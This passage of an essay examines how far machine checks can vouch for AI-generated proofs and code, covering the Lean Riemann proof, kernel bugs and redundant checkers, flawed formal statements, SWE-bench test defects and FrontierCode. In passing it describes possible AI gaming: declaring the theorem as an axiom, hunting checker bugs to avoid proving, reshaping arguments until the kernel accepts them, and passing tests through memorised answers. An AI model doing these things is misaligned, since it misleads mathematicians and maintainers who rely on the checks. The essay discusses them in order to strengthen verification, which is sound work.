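The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib certified it as correct the next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could do this because the statement takes up only two lines. In ordinary notation, it covers every complex number *s*:

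$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, and Re(*s*) is the real part of *s*. The function is also zero at the negative even numbers, which the hypothesis has always excluded. It is undefined at 1.

The communities had to confirm four things:

| Question | How they answered it |
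|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's version |
| Do the 17 million lines prove that statement, and not a similar one? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with a separate file that held only the statement |
| Does the proof add any assumptions? | A Lean command listed every axiom it uses |
| Is every step valid? | Several checkers, written by different people, accepted it |

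The third question matters because Lean lets an author declare an axiom, which the kernel then accepts without proof. An AI could therefore "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by first declaring it an axiom. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. The command reveals both. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland's fastest check took a little over three minutes on 64 processor threads.

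Only the first question required people to judge what something meant, and they had mostly done that already. Mathlib had definitions of the zeta function and the hypothesis that anyone could inspect, so nobody had to rely on a definition that came with the proof.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also made with Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed all his checks the next day. The new proof was more than 200 times shorter, but the statement was identical, so anyone who wanted to know whether the theorem was true had the same amount to read as before.

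The shorter proof should be more useful to people who want to know why the theorem is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with AI tools from three companies. The 22 November draft had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove outright. Mathematicians therefore knew the proof was correct before they had a complete explanation of it in ordinary mathematical language. The case for partial edits requires that signers understand the work they sign, and a work can pass a nearly perfect check without meeting that condition.

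### Errors in the checker

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and AI agents have become very good at finding bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes how in July the kernel and an outdated copy of a second checker both accepted a false disproof of a famous conjecture, each because of a different bug. Developers fixed Lean's bug within days.

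Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so a false proof would have to get past all of them. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, and also wrote a proof that con-leche cannot accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. Con-leche later accepted the Riemann proof, and so did other checkers that people had written independently. Their agreement matters because it would be a problem if Claude's checker were the only evidence for Claude's theorem.

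An agent might also look for a bug because that is easier than proving the theorem. According to *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* nevertheless puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones and recommends the strictest checks for them. That seems sensible, since the extra checks take only computer time.

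### Statements that are hard to check

The Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to state in Lean, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept the statement, but no one can prove it. A mistake that makes the statement weaker than the author intended is more dangerous, because the AI may prove the weaker statement and every checker will correctly accept the proof.

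The statement can also depend on many definitions. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in the theorem's statement. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of those definitions carefully. An expert could read all 5,600 lines, but it would take a long time, and an error in one definition could change what the theorem means.

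OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, according to Xena, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that when AI translates a written proof into Lean, it may change the argument until the kernel accepts it. They show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved if the Lean statement expresses it correctly, but a reader who relies on a step in the written proof has to check that step herself, because the machine checked a different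 argument.

### What software tests cover

Con-leche shows that AI can write a whole program and prove that it works. But the program's job, to accept only valid proofs, is easy to state. Few people could write such a statement for a tool-rental system or a website, so most software relies on tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer.

Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. The test of the tool-rental shop's report, for example, did not cover late fees. Even a function that takes just two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years.

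SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to write good tests even for known problems. It is a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model sees the description and the code but not the tests. Its change must pass tests that failed before the original fix, and others that check that nothing else broke. For more than a year, companies used the results to show how well their models could program.

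OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it in February. The first was the tests. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models did not solve reliably, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned.
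- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests also covered two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that its model had trouble solving, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. It still amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, even though three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

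The other reason was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short hint, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than the problem's ID. A model that has memorized the answer can pass a test without being able to solve the problem.

OpenAI's audit covered correct code that failed tests. Incorrect code that passes is worse for a signer, and looking at problems that models failed is a poor way to find it. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, addressed this more directly by comparing patches that passed with what maintainers would accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's finding that models with high scores often write patches that human maintainers would reject. Maintainers may reject a patch for its style or design as well as its errors, so the finding doesn't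 show how many of the passing patches were wrong. But a maintainer still can't safely merge a patch just because it passed.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the code

FrontierCode is meant to measure what those tests leave out. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, asked more than 20 experienced open-source developers to write tasks based on projects they maintain and to list the requirements a change must meet before they would merge it. They spent over 40 hours on each task. A change scores zero if it fails any requirement marked as blocking. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the requirements it meets.

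Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version from October, with larger changes and short, informal instructions. The model has to work out what the maintainer wants but did not say. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of the code when a related part has the same bug, and a good solution fixes both.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in October, at 45.5%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These scores suggest that even the best models often leave something for a reviewer to fix. Because a change can earn partial credit, a score of 49.1% does not mean that maintainers would merge about half of the model's work.

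Maintainers miss things as well. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's model answer differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding unusual cases that the original code handled badly. One of its AI agents found a security flaw in code a project had already accepted. A careful specification can therefore be a better check than a maintainer's approval, but few teams can spend 40 hours writing one for every change.

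### How much a machine can check in other kinds of work

Whole generation is safest where people can state the intended result precisely and a program can check it. The table goes from the kind of work where this is easiest to the kind where it is hardest:

| Kind of work | What a program can confirm | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Every step, and the absence of extra assumptions | Whether the statement and definitions mean what people intended |
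| Typed and tested code | That the parts fit together and the tested cases work | Untested cases, the design, and whether the tests ask for the right thing |
| Figures from company filings | That each number matches the filing | Whether it is the right number to use, and what is missing |
| Legal argument | That a case exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the case supports the point, and which precedents hurt the client |
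| Photograph used as evidence | That the file has not changed since a camera or program signed it | Whether the picture shows what was there |

Typed code states what kind of data each part accepts, so a type checker can reject some mistakes, such as adding a date to a price, before the code runs. In DELEGATE-52, models also did far less damage to Python code than to the average document, perhaps because developers can train models on tasks that a machine can grade.

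A program that searched for exact quotations would have caught all 21 false quotations in Amir Mostafavi's opening brief. It would also have needed to interpret the court's opinion to catch the sentence in the Kansas patent brief that stated the opposite of what an appeals court had decided. A photograph can often be checked only against the scene itself, which no longer exists. A fully generated picture of seized drugs can't be evidence of what the police found, however realistic it looks.

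### Where partial generation still helps

Partial edits help most with the kinds of work near the bottom of the table, because they give a program something to check. Nobody can formally define a correct photograph of an evidence table, but if an officer has the original, a program can confirm that every pixel outside the mask is the same. A program can also confirm that nineteen pages of a twenty-page brief have not changed since the lawyer last read them. She still has to judge the remaining page and its effects on the other nineteen, because no program can do that reliably.

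The Riemann proof also relied on a boundary. The separate file with the statement fixed the part that people had approved, as the area outside a mask does. The AI could write millions of lines as long as they proved exactly that statement. A limit on the number of lines would have prevented the proof without making anything easier to check.

Small edits still matter when the AI works on the specification, because a person has to understand every line of it. If a developer asks a model to write both a program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the tests will still pass. She would do better to write the tests herself, or to limit the model to small changes in them and read each diff. The program can then be any length, if the tests cover what matters. For most software, tests don't yet cover enough to replace reading the code.

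### Who answers for a verified result

A machine-checked proof can establish that a result follows from its assumptions, but not who is responsible for using the result. Suppose a hospital commissions a program to calculate doses of a drug, and an AI writes the whole program with a proof that no dose will ever exceed 40 milligrams per kilogram. The proof is valid, but the limit should have been 4, and a child receives ten times the safe dose from a program that meets its specification.

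Here an investigator learns most by asking who wrote "40" and who approved it. They had one number to get right and every opportunity to check it, so blaming them is fairer than blaming a doctor who had a minute to read a long AI draft. Someone else decided to use the program on children and should have asked whether the limit was meant for them. All of these people are easier to hold responsible if the hospital recorded their decisions. If the AI also chose the limit and nobody reviewed it, the proof is still valid, but no one can explain why 40 was considered safe.
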